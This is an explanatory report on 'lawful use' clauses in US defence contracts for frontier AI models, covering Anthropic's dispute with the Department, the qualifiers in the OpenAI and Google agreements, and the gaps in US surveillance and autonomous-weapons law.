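# "Lawful use" clauses in government AI contracts and the safeguards of frontier AI developers

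## What is a "lawful use" clause, and which safeguards does it meet?

A "lawful use" clause is a term in a government contract that lets the government use an AI system for any purpose the law permits. The wording varies ("any lawful use", "all lawful uses", "lawful operational use"), but in each version the limit on what the government may do is the law rather than the developer's own list of forbidden uses. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish such lists. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense has been buying their models and pressing them to set the lists aside.

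Suppose an analyst wants to run a model over location records that the government bought from a data broker, and some of the records are about Americans. If the contract for the model has only a lawful-use clause, the analyst just has to check whether any law forbids the job. A named prohibition is a term that forbids a stated use whether or not the law allows it. If the contract has one on domestic surveillance, the analyst has to check whether the job falls under it.

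The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and both names appear in the documents. Its main suppliers of frontier models are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and, until early 2026, Anthropic (Claude). Almost none of their agreements have been released in full. The public knows about them through redacted contract papers, court filings, company statements and press reports, which sometimes conflict.

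### Training, filters and paper

A developer can limit a model through its training, through software that runs around it, or through a document that the customer signs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department, gives the fullest official description of how these fit together. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and the effects of that training stay with the model wherever it is deployed. Anthropic also runs safeguards around the commercial version that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of Claude.

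Since March 2025, the Department had instead used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Department used the model.

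Press accounts had been split on that last point. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* cites one unnamed source who doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use, and another who insisted that Anthropic had visibility and was confident that users followed its policies. The court's account is better evidence because it lists Anthropic's lack of direct visibility among the undisputed facts.

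A lawful-use clause therefore affects the usage policy first. It replaces one promise with another, and if the old promise was the only obstacle to a use, that use is no longer blocked. The model can still refuse requests, because signing a contract doesn't change its training or turn off its filters. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to get the agency a usable model.

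A customer that wants few refusals therefore has to ask for a different model as well as different contract wording, and there is some evidence that the Department did. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a contract document released under the Freedom of Information Act called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI is right, the document still shows what the Department wanted, but it doesn't show what the Department received.

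In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its public account of its classified-network deal, OpenAI argued that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because its models run only in the cloud and it keeps its "safety stack" working. A safety stack is the set of technical safeguards a developer operates around a model, such as classifiers that flag or block requests. A lawful-use clause is compatible with a safety stack, at least until the stack blocks a lawful request from the customer.

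### Why a published policy is not yet a term

A usage policy on a website binds only those who have agreed to it. It becomes a contract term when the contract includes its text, attaches it, or cites it as applying to the customer. Until then, it states what the company intends, and the company can change its mind. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of service until 2024, and that Google dropped a similar ban on weapons and surveillance work a year later. A ban in a signed contract is harder for the customer to ignore, and harder for the company to drop because the customer may hold the company to the text.

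Anthropic's two prohibitions were contractually binding because the companies that supplied Claude to the Department had agreed to the policy containing them. Outsiders mostly have to trust that the other developers' contracts include their policies. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's public red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the released version of that agreement.

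### How the government buys a model

Whether a developer's policy gets into the contract depends a good deal on the route of purchase.

The simplest route is a commercial-product contract. The agency buys roughly what any business would, and the terms usually start from the vendor's standard licence, including its usage policy. Many such purchases go through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* describes GSA's Multiple Award Schedule as a contracting programme open to agencies across the government. In August 2025, GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

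An other transaction agreement is a government agreement, often for a prototype, made outside most ordinary procurement rules. Fewer clauses are compulsory, so the parties write more of the terms themselves. A developer with something the government badly wants can bargain to include its limits, though the government is equally free to bargain for their removal. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expected the Department's 2026 strategy to increase its reliance on such flexible instruments.

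The remaining route is through a partner. One company may develop the model, another host it and a third build it into the finished application, an arrangement that Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) treats as common in federal work. Claude reached the military's classified systems this way, through the data-analysis contractor Palantir. This arrangement involves at least two contracts, one between the developer and the partner and one between the partner and the agency, and the developer may have no contract with the model's users. The developer's usage policy binds the partner, but it binds the agency only if the partner has written it into the contract with the agency.

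A partner also has a problem if it promises the government any lawful use but its licence from the developer forbids some lawful uses, because it has no right to deliver what it promised. That may be why the Department asked Anthropic for a provision covering both the Department and its contractors and subcontractors.

### Where the clause came from

On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. In them, the four companies agree to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", to brief the Department on the future direction of their models, and to forecast the risks of their own products. The passages that The Intercept published contain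 no lawful-use clause, but the redactions are so extensive that this is only weak evidence that the agreements lacked one. Anthropic won its award while its two prohibitions were in force.

That autumn, according to the court record, the Department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions on Claude and make it available "for all lawful uses". The Department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. From December he exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary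 for research and engineering.

While they were still negotiating, the demand became general policy. In a strategy memorandum circulated on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language into any DoW contract" for AI services. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported that the task went to Michael's research office, but the signed text gives it to the acquisition office.

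Hegseth's sentence does not distinguish between new and existing contracts. It mentions usage policies but not trained refusals or filters, although the sentence just before it rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'". It is an order to officials, so, like a developer's published policy, it binds the other side only once it is in a contract that both have signed. Its main practical effect is on who wins contracts. Holland & Knight warned contractors that selection might come to depend on willingness to support unconstrained lawful military uses, in tension with ordinary commercial guardrails and acceptable-use policies.

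### Whether a standard clause exists

As of late October 2026, there is no public sign that the Department has issued the standard clause Hegseth ordered. Two days before the deadline, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to him that the Department had disclosed only that its newest AI contracts allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems (Warren, 2026). She requested the full text and asked whether every company had signed the same terms. On 26 October, Toh and Mullins (2026) still wrote only that the deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

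The Department has issued standard AI contract language on another subject, to enforce the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The wording comes from guidance by its contracting-policy chief, John Tenaglia, which Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Under the guidance, officials may require a vendor to hand over its acceptable-use policy, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Receiving the policy does not commit a contracting officer to following it.

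Civilian purchasing came closer than defence to having a standard, published lawful-use clause. GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful purpose", but GSA removed the provision in June, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* notes. In defence, lawful-use terms are known only from individual deals.

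### Who accepted and who refused

The clause mattered little while the models stayed on unclassified networks, where one source told Axios that people would mostly use them for slides. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards there. The difficult negotiations were over classified networks, and xAI was reportedly the first of the three to accept "all lawful use" at any level of classification. OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, with added limits whose force is disputed. Anthropic refused the clause, and the government moved to exclude the company.

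Press counts of the companies that joined on 1 May differ because the list grew during the day. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) counted six that morning and mentioned Google separately. The Department of War's first press release named seven, and the Department added Oracle that afternoon, according to an update in Breaking Defense (2026). The current text of the Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It describes all eight agreements as "for lawful operational use", while Oracle (2026) announced its own as "for lawful use". A press release is weak evidence of contract wording. Several of the eight are also better known for selling chips or cloud space than for developing frontier models.

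The US government has issued two supply-chain-risk designations against Anthropic, which are formal findings that let an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court struck down one of the designations and another court upheld the other. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

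| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI win agreements of up to $200 million each | Official announcement (CDAO); redacted contract text |
| Autumn 2025 | The Department asks Anthropic for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil; Anthropic keeps two prohibitions | Court record |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language within 180 days | Published memorandum |
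| February 2026 | xAI accepts "all lawful use"; a deal for classified systems follows by 23 February | Press reports, one citing an unnamed source |
| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic publicly refuses to drop its two prohibitions | Court record |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI signs for classified networks; the President orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Redacted contract text; court record |
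| Late April 2026 | News of Google's classified agreement breaks | Press reports |
| 1 May 2026 | The Department announces eight companies "for lawful operational use" | Official announcement |
| 27 August 2026 | A district court strikes down one designation of Anthropic | Court record |
| 25 September 2026 | An appeals court upholds the other, so the Department may keep removing Anthropic's products | Harris and Cho |

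## If only the law sets the limit, what does the law forbid?

Under a contract that has only a lawful-use clause, the analyst with the purchased location records needs to know whether any law forbids the job. No federal statute bans "mass domestic surveillance" under that name, and none bans fully autonomous weapons. American surveillance law mostly regulates how the government gets information. It has far fewer rules about what officials may do with information they already hold, which is usually when they would use an AI model. The main specific rule on autonomous weapons is a policy that the Department wrote for itself and can rewrite.

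### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so police need a warrant from a judge in most criminal investigations. This limit applies only if the government's conduct counts as a search. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that officials do not carry out a search when they get records that a person has already shared with a business, such as bank records or dialled phone numbers.

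*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception to this "third-party doctrine". The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone, using a court order that required less proof than a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that getting seven or more days of such records is a search and generally needs a warrant, because the records reveal so much about a person's life. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow, writing that it did not call security cameras into question or consider collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. Because the government had demanded the records from phone companies, the Court had no reason to decide whether buying such records also requires a warrant.

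### Foreign targets and American messages

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. To get the order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, has a lower bar because its targets are foreigners abroad. The government can compel American communications companies to hand over a target's messages without a separate court order for each target. Instead, the special court reviews the agencies' procedures for choosing targets and for keeping and searching the messages each year. Agencies may not target Americans, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. But if a foreign target emails someone in Ohio, the agency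 gets the email. This is called "incidental collection", and over many targets it brings in a large number of Americans' messages.

Agencies can later search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. In 2024 Congress barred the FBI from most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, but a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote. Congress set that version of the law to expire in April 2026, and any renewal may have changed the details.

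The search rules are hard to apply to AI models. The 2024 text defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications. An analyst who types in a name has clearly made a query, but it is less clear that a model has made one if it reads a whole collection and flags whatever looks suspicious. Government lawyers would be the first to decide whether that counts.

### Rules for military intelligence

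Much American intelligence collection happens abroad and outside FISA, under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Department's 2016 manual of procedures forbids its intelligence components from collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech. It also requires extra scrutiny for collection that would bring in a lot of sensitive information about Americans. However, it counts anything "available to the public by subscription or purchase" as publicly available, and the rules for such information are looser.

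*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest essay on Astral Codex Ten whose writers say they are not lawyers, is more useful for the questions it raises than for its account of the law. It claims that the government uses the word "collecting" only for searching a database. That is out of date for the Department. Under the 2016 manual, an intelligence component has collected information once it receives it.

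The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. It keeps soldiers from making arrests or carrying out searches for the police. It does not forbid military intelligence work, and another statute lets the military give police any relevant information it picked up during normal operations. The Act is probably irrelevant if the analyst is looking for foreign spies, but it may well forbid the job if a police force has asked the military to find suspects for it.

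### Buying the data instead

None of these laws clearly stops the government from buying the analyst's location records. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) complained that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. This accurately describes what agencies do. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data. The National Security Agency, also part of the Department, later confirmed to him that it buys some records of Americans' internet traffic.

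The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from freely giving customer records to the government. It predates the large trade in data from phone apps, and it generally doesn't cover brokers who have no direct relationship with the customer. An agency can therefore buy from a broker the kind of data it would have to demand from a phone company. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it.

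*Carpenter* did not deal with purchased data, so Astral Codex Ten is too optimistic in treating it as the main enforceable exception to the government's freedom to use such data. A court could extend the decision's reasoning that far, but agencies have acted on the view that it does not cover purchases.

The remaining limits are mostly agencies' internal rules. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that its staff needed special approval to search its US location data, and that they had received it five times in two and a half years. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the records federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. So the analyst can probably go ahead if the right superior approves and the purpose is not simply to monitor people's political activity.

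### Who decides what is lawful

Government lawyers are the first to decide what all of these rules allow, often in secret, and a court may never review their decision. To sue, people normally have to show that the surveillance harmed them, which is hard if they can't find out whether it happened. Even when people know about the surveillance, their lawsuits can fail. In the late 1960s the Army gathered information on civilians' political activity, much of it from news reports and public meetings, and stored it in a computer system. When some of those civilians sued, the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that courts could not hear a complaint about the mere existence of such a system.

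| Rule | Who interprets it first | How a court might review it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Agency and Justice Department lawyers | A defendant challenges evidence, or someone who can show harm sues |
| FISA, Section 702 | Agency and Justice Department lawyers | The special court reviews the procedures each year; a defendant who has received notice can challenge evidence |
| Executive Order 12333 | Agency lawyers, under procedures the attorney general approved | Rarely, because the order creates no right to sue |
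| Posse Comitatus Act | Military and Justice Department lawyers | A defendant challenges evidence, or a state sues over a deployment; prosecutions are almost unknown |
| Purchased data | Agency lawyers, under agency policy | Rarely, because few people learn that an agency bought their data |

Courts sometimes rule against the government. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a decision released in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for a US resident's messages without a warrant. But the searches were more than a decade old by then, and the judge still let the government use the evidence.

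A legal interpretation can last for years before a court rejects it, as the history of bulk phone records shows. Astral Codex Ten recounts that lawyers in George W. Bush's Justice Department claimed the President could authorise mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants, and that other officials in the department threatened to resign over it. The phone programme moved under FISA in 2006, with the FISA court's approval. The public learned the details in 2013 from Edward Snowden's leaks. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. A company that had signed a lawful-use clause in 2007 would have had little basis in its contract for refusing to help with the programme, because the only court to have reviewed it had approved it.

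### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The law of war applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause excessive civilian harm, and US criminal law punishes serious violations. None of these laws requires a human decision at any particular point in an attack. The rule on autonomy itself is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

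The directive bans neither. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The requirement does not mean manual control, or even a human in the loop. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

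The vagueness leaves room for different situations. A ship's missile defences may have seconds to respond, while a commander planning a raid may have days. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Astral Codex Ten objects that the institution deciding what is appropriate also wants to use the weapon.

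The directive's procedure is more demanding than its central phrase. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military puts them into use. In the first review, the officials must check that:

- the design allows for human judgment;
- the weapon will keep to the time and area that its commander intends, or else stop or ask for further input;
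- the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets;
- there are plans for realistic testing;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The second review requires evidence that the weapon works as planned and that its operators have adequate training. A substantial change to the software or the intended targets restarts the review process.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any other weapon, but the waiver provision doesn't list the human-judgment requirement among the things he can set aside. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Department to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. The public can't easily tell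 whether it has done either. A spokesperson declined to comment when DefenseScoop asked about particular weapons (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

The first difficulty is whether the directive applies to a frontier AI model at all. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapon systems. A language model that drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve might be excluded, or might count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fit.

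The definitions are also hard to apply in combat. In an example from Just Security, an officer sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones search the area and attack individual tanks, the officer arguably hasn't selected those targets, so the attack has changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous.

A weapon could also pass every review and still violate Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare, because the directive only requires the Department itself to find the use acceptable.

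### A directive compared with a statute

A statute has to pass Congress, and a president can't repeal it alone. It can create crimes, cut off money for a forbidden weapon or give someone the right to sue. The deputy secretary of defense approved Directive 3000.09, and the Department's leadership can replace it without a vote in Congress. The directive binds officials and soldiers as an internal order, but gives developers and victims of attacks no clear right to enforce it. Human Rights Watch points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone strikes.

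The directive may not count as "the law" under a lawful-use clause, because a departmental policy is not a statute. A clause that permits any lawful use and cites nothing else could therefore allow a use that the directive forbids. Some agreements do cite the directive, so their exact wording matters.

A statute passed in 2023 gives the directive a little support by requiring the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to it. The statute does not give Congress a veto over changes.

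The directive was due for revision in 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Department 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By late October there was no public report of a new version, though the Department could have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, but does not specify whether the human-judgment requirement should become stricter or looser. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" as implying that the Department would reassess its earlier restraints.

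### Is existing law enough?

Amodei argues that surveillance law has not kept up with what AI can do at scale. One purchased record may be harmless, but a model can combine thousands into a full picture of someone's life, and can do this for everyone at once. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a government that searches a month of text messages to find a dissident's supporters. A keyword search would miss anyone who doesn't use the dissident's name, and reading every message would take too many people. A model could read them all and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

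The essay is too confident in calling this a lawful use today. A score based on political speech would face restrictions under the Privacy Act and the Department's own manual. But the manual forbids collecting information *solely* to monitor protected activity, so an official who could state another purpose, such as finding foreign agents, would have a much better case.

The general argument is older than current AI. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a car covertly with a team of five agents cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker used for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. AI similarly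 lowers the cost of analysis. Courts can respond by treating a cheap new technique as a search, as they did in *Carpenter*, but that ruling came seven years after the FBI had sought the records.

The government answers that its existing duties apply to AI. The June memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that this puts accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. There is a democratic case for this arrangement, because elected leaders, unlike software companies, answer to voters. Amodei accepts part of that case, writing that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

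Letting the law set the limit works when a law already forbids the conduct. Using AI to wiretap Americans without a court order is as illegal as doing it by hand. But critics of the government's use of purchased data complain that no law clearly forbids it, and a ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds nothing there. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the memorandum's references to rights and privacy law "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Outside oversight has also weakened. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum.

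The two sides are closer on weapons than their public argument suggested. Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. He objects that today's models are unreliable and that proper oversight doesn't exist yet. A Department that strictly followed the directive's testing rules would reject an unreliable weapon. Astral Codex Ten raises a problem that testing can't solve. A perfectly reliable autonomous weapon would carry out an illegal order to fire on protesters, which soldiers could refuse.

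Several members of Congress think the existing rules need to be put into law. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three Senate bills. Elissa Slotkin's would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict AI in domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Adam Schiff's would keep a human commander in charge of any use of force. Senator Mark Kelly instead added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. By late July the House had passed its own version of that bill, but the Senate's had stalled after a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy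 Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

Writing current policy into law would make the policy harder to change, but it would also preserve its gaps. Schiff's bill, for example, would prohibit the Department from acquiring personal data "in violation of federal privacy protections". Under the government's reading of *Carpenter*, buying the analyst's location records does not violate those protections.

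## What do the qualifiers in the known agreements do?

Existing law leaves gaps around purchased data and autonomous weapons, so a developer that wants a firmer limit has to get it from other terms in the contract. OpenAI and Google both accepted lawful-use clauses, and both agreements also list things the Department will not or should not do. Nearly every item contains a qualifier, a word or phrase that narrows the prohibition. For example, a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" applies only to monitoring that has no constraints.

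The evidence for what these agreements say is uneven. OpenAI has published several passages of its agreement on its website, but not the whole contract. Google's terms are known only from a single press report, and there is no public text of xAI's. Anthropic's two prohibitions appear in court papers and in the company's statements.

### OpenAI's original text

The passage OpenAI published in February begins by letting the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". "Applicable law" adds nothing to "lawful". The Department sets its own operational requirements, so that qualifier is as likely to justify a use as to prevent one. The protocols could be a real limit, but the passage doesn't name them or specify who established them.

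Under the next sentence, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" exempts any arrangement in which a person makes the final decision, such as an officer approving targets the model has proposed.

The condition about human control permits much more. The Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment rather than human control, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out. A government lawyer could therefore argue that no policy requires human control, and that the ban never applies. On a more charitable reading, "human control" is shorthand for the directive's standard, and the contract would forbid only what the directive forbids.

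OpenAI's public red line has neither qualifier. It rules out any use of the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Someone who read only the red line would expect a much broader ban than the contract contains.

OpenAI's red line on high-stakes automated decisions (the company's example is "social credit" systems) has a similar gap. The contract bars the model only from decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under law, regulation or policy. If no existing rule requires a person to approve a citizen's score, this clause doesn't stop the model from assigning one.

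The weapons passage ends by requiring rigorous testing of AI before it is put into autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This requirement could keep an unreliable model out of a weapon, but it also implies that the Department may use a model that passes.

On surveillance, the original text bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". "U.S. persons" is a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents, so the ban doesn't protect a foreign student in Boston. Because the ban covers only "unconstrained" monitoring, it allows monitoring with almost any limit, such as a date range or a supervisor's approval. "Private information" may leave out a data broker's records, because the Department's intelligence manual treats anything the public can buy as publicly available. "As consistent with these authorities" is hard to parse,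 but it probably ties the ban to the laws cited just before it, and those laws don't clearly forbid buying the data.

The text also requires intelligence work with private information to follow directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". An analyst looking for foreign spies could state such a purpose, but one who wanted a list of protest organisers would struggle to. The remaining sentence, on domestic law enforcement, permits whatever the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit.

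Astral Codex Ten concluded from this original text that the contract does not restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons any more than the law already does. That is nearly right. The text's main addition is that the Department now owes OpenAI, by contract, some duties it previously had only under its own rules.

### The March amendment

According to the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, OpenAI began negotiating the deal on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted that this was not enough time. On Monday 2 March, the company published two additional sentences that it had worked out with the Department.

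Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The wording also states that the Department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through buying or using commercial personal data.

The amendment is a real improvement because it contains neither "unconstrained" nor "mass", so it could protect one person as well as a million. It also mentions purchased data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, thought this went beyond current law and would be a welcome restriction if both sides applied it in good faith.

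The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still allow a model to process some Americans' data. For example, a model reading a foreign target's messages may come across an American's without anyone having set out to watch the American. It is less clear whether an analyst may run a model over location records for an entire American city to find one foreign agent, knowing that nearly all the records belong to Americans. The amendment forbids this search if "intentionally" covers anything the user knows will happen, but may allow it if the word covers only the user's purpose. The published sentences don't specify which meaning applies.

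The amendment also opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". A government lawyer could read this as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. But the reference to purchased data would then have almost no effect, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. Courts also tend to give a specific term priority over a general one, which would help OpenAI if the Department argued that the permission for "all lawful purposes" overrides the ban. An unpublished term on how the parts of the contract relate to each other could change either result.

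To test the wording, Carson imagined an "evil" general counsel at the Department who wanted to get around it. This lawyer would argue that "surveillance" has its technical meaning from FISA, roughly the interception of communications, so analysing purchased records doesn't count. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" both imply watching over time, and that tracking requires a particular target. On this reading, the Department could still ask the model who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March, because that is a single search with no named target.

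The argument about "surveillance" is weaker than Carson makes it sound. FISA defines the narrower phrase "electronic surveillance", which the amendment doesn't use. The amendment also lists purchased data as one means of carrying out the forbidden conduct, so a definition that left out purchased data would make little sense. His argument about one-off searches is harder to answer, since tracking and monitoring normally take time.

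Carson was also suspicious of the phrase "the Department understands", which he thought a lawyer could present as weaker than a plain "this limitation prohibits". But the Department has signed a statement of what it takes the limit to mean, and a court might well hold it to that.

OpenAI also reported, without quoting the wording, that the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This exclusion may be a stronger limit than the new sentences, because those agencies are among the known buyers of Americans' data. It is unclear whether it covers intelligence staff in an ordinary military command.

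OpenAI tells critics in its FAQ that it is confident the agreement can't lead to mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, citing its technical safeguards and existing law as well as the contract's wording. It also says that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excludes it from lawful use. The amended text supports the claim about the contract much better than the original did.

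Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, said the company was "not looking for loopholes" but acknowledged that "the devil is in the details", according to The Decoder. OpenAI's good faith doesn't settle what the qualifiers mean, because the Department's lawyers will be the first to interpret them.

### Google's and xAI's terms

All public details of the wording of Google's classified agreement come from one late-April report in The Information, which cited one unnamed person. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, relayed the report's main points. According to the report, the agreement permits "any lawful government purpose". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed through its own source that Google had agreed to "all lawful use", but did not separately confirm the other reported terms.

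The clause the report quotes names two uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, followed by the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". The parties agree that the system is "not intended for" these uses and "should not" be put to them. "Not intended for" describes the product's purpose. "Should not" is weaker than the "will not" and "shall not" in OpenAI's text. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, treats "shall" as an order and "should" as an expectation that officials can depart from when it doesn't suit the circumstances. The regulation may not govern this agreement, but government lawyers will know that it distinguishes between the two words.

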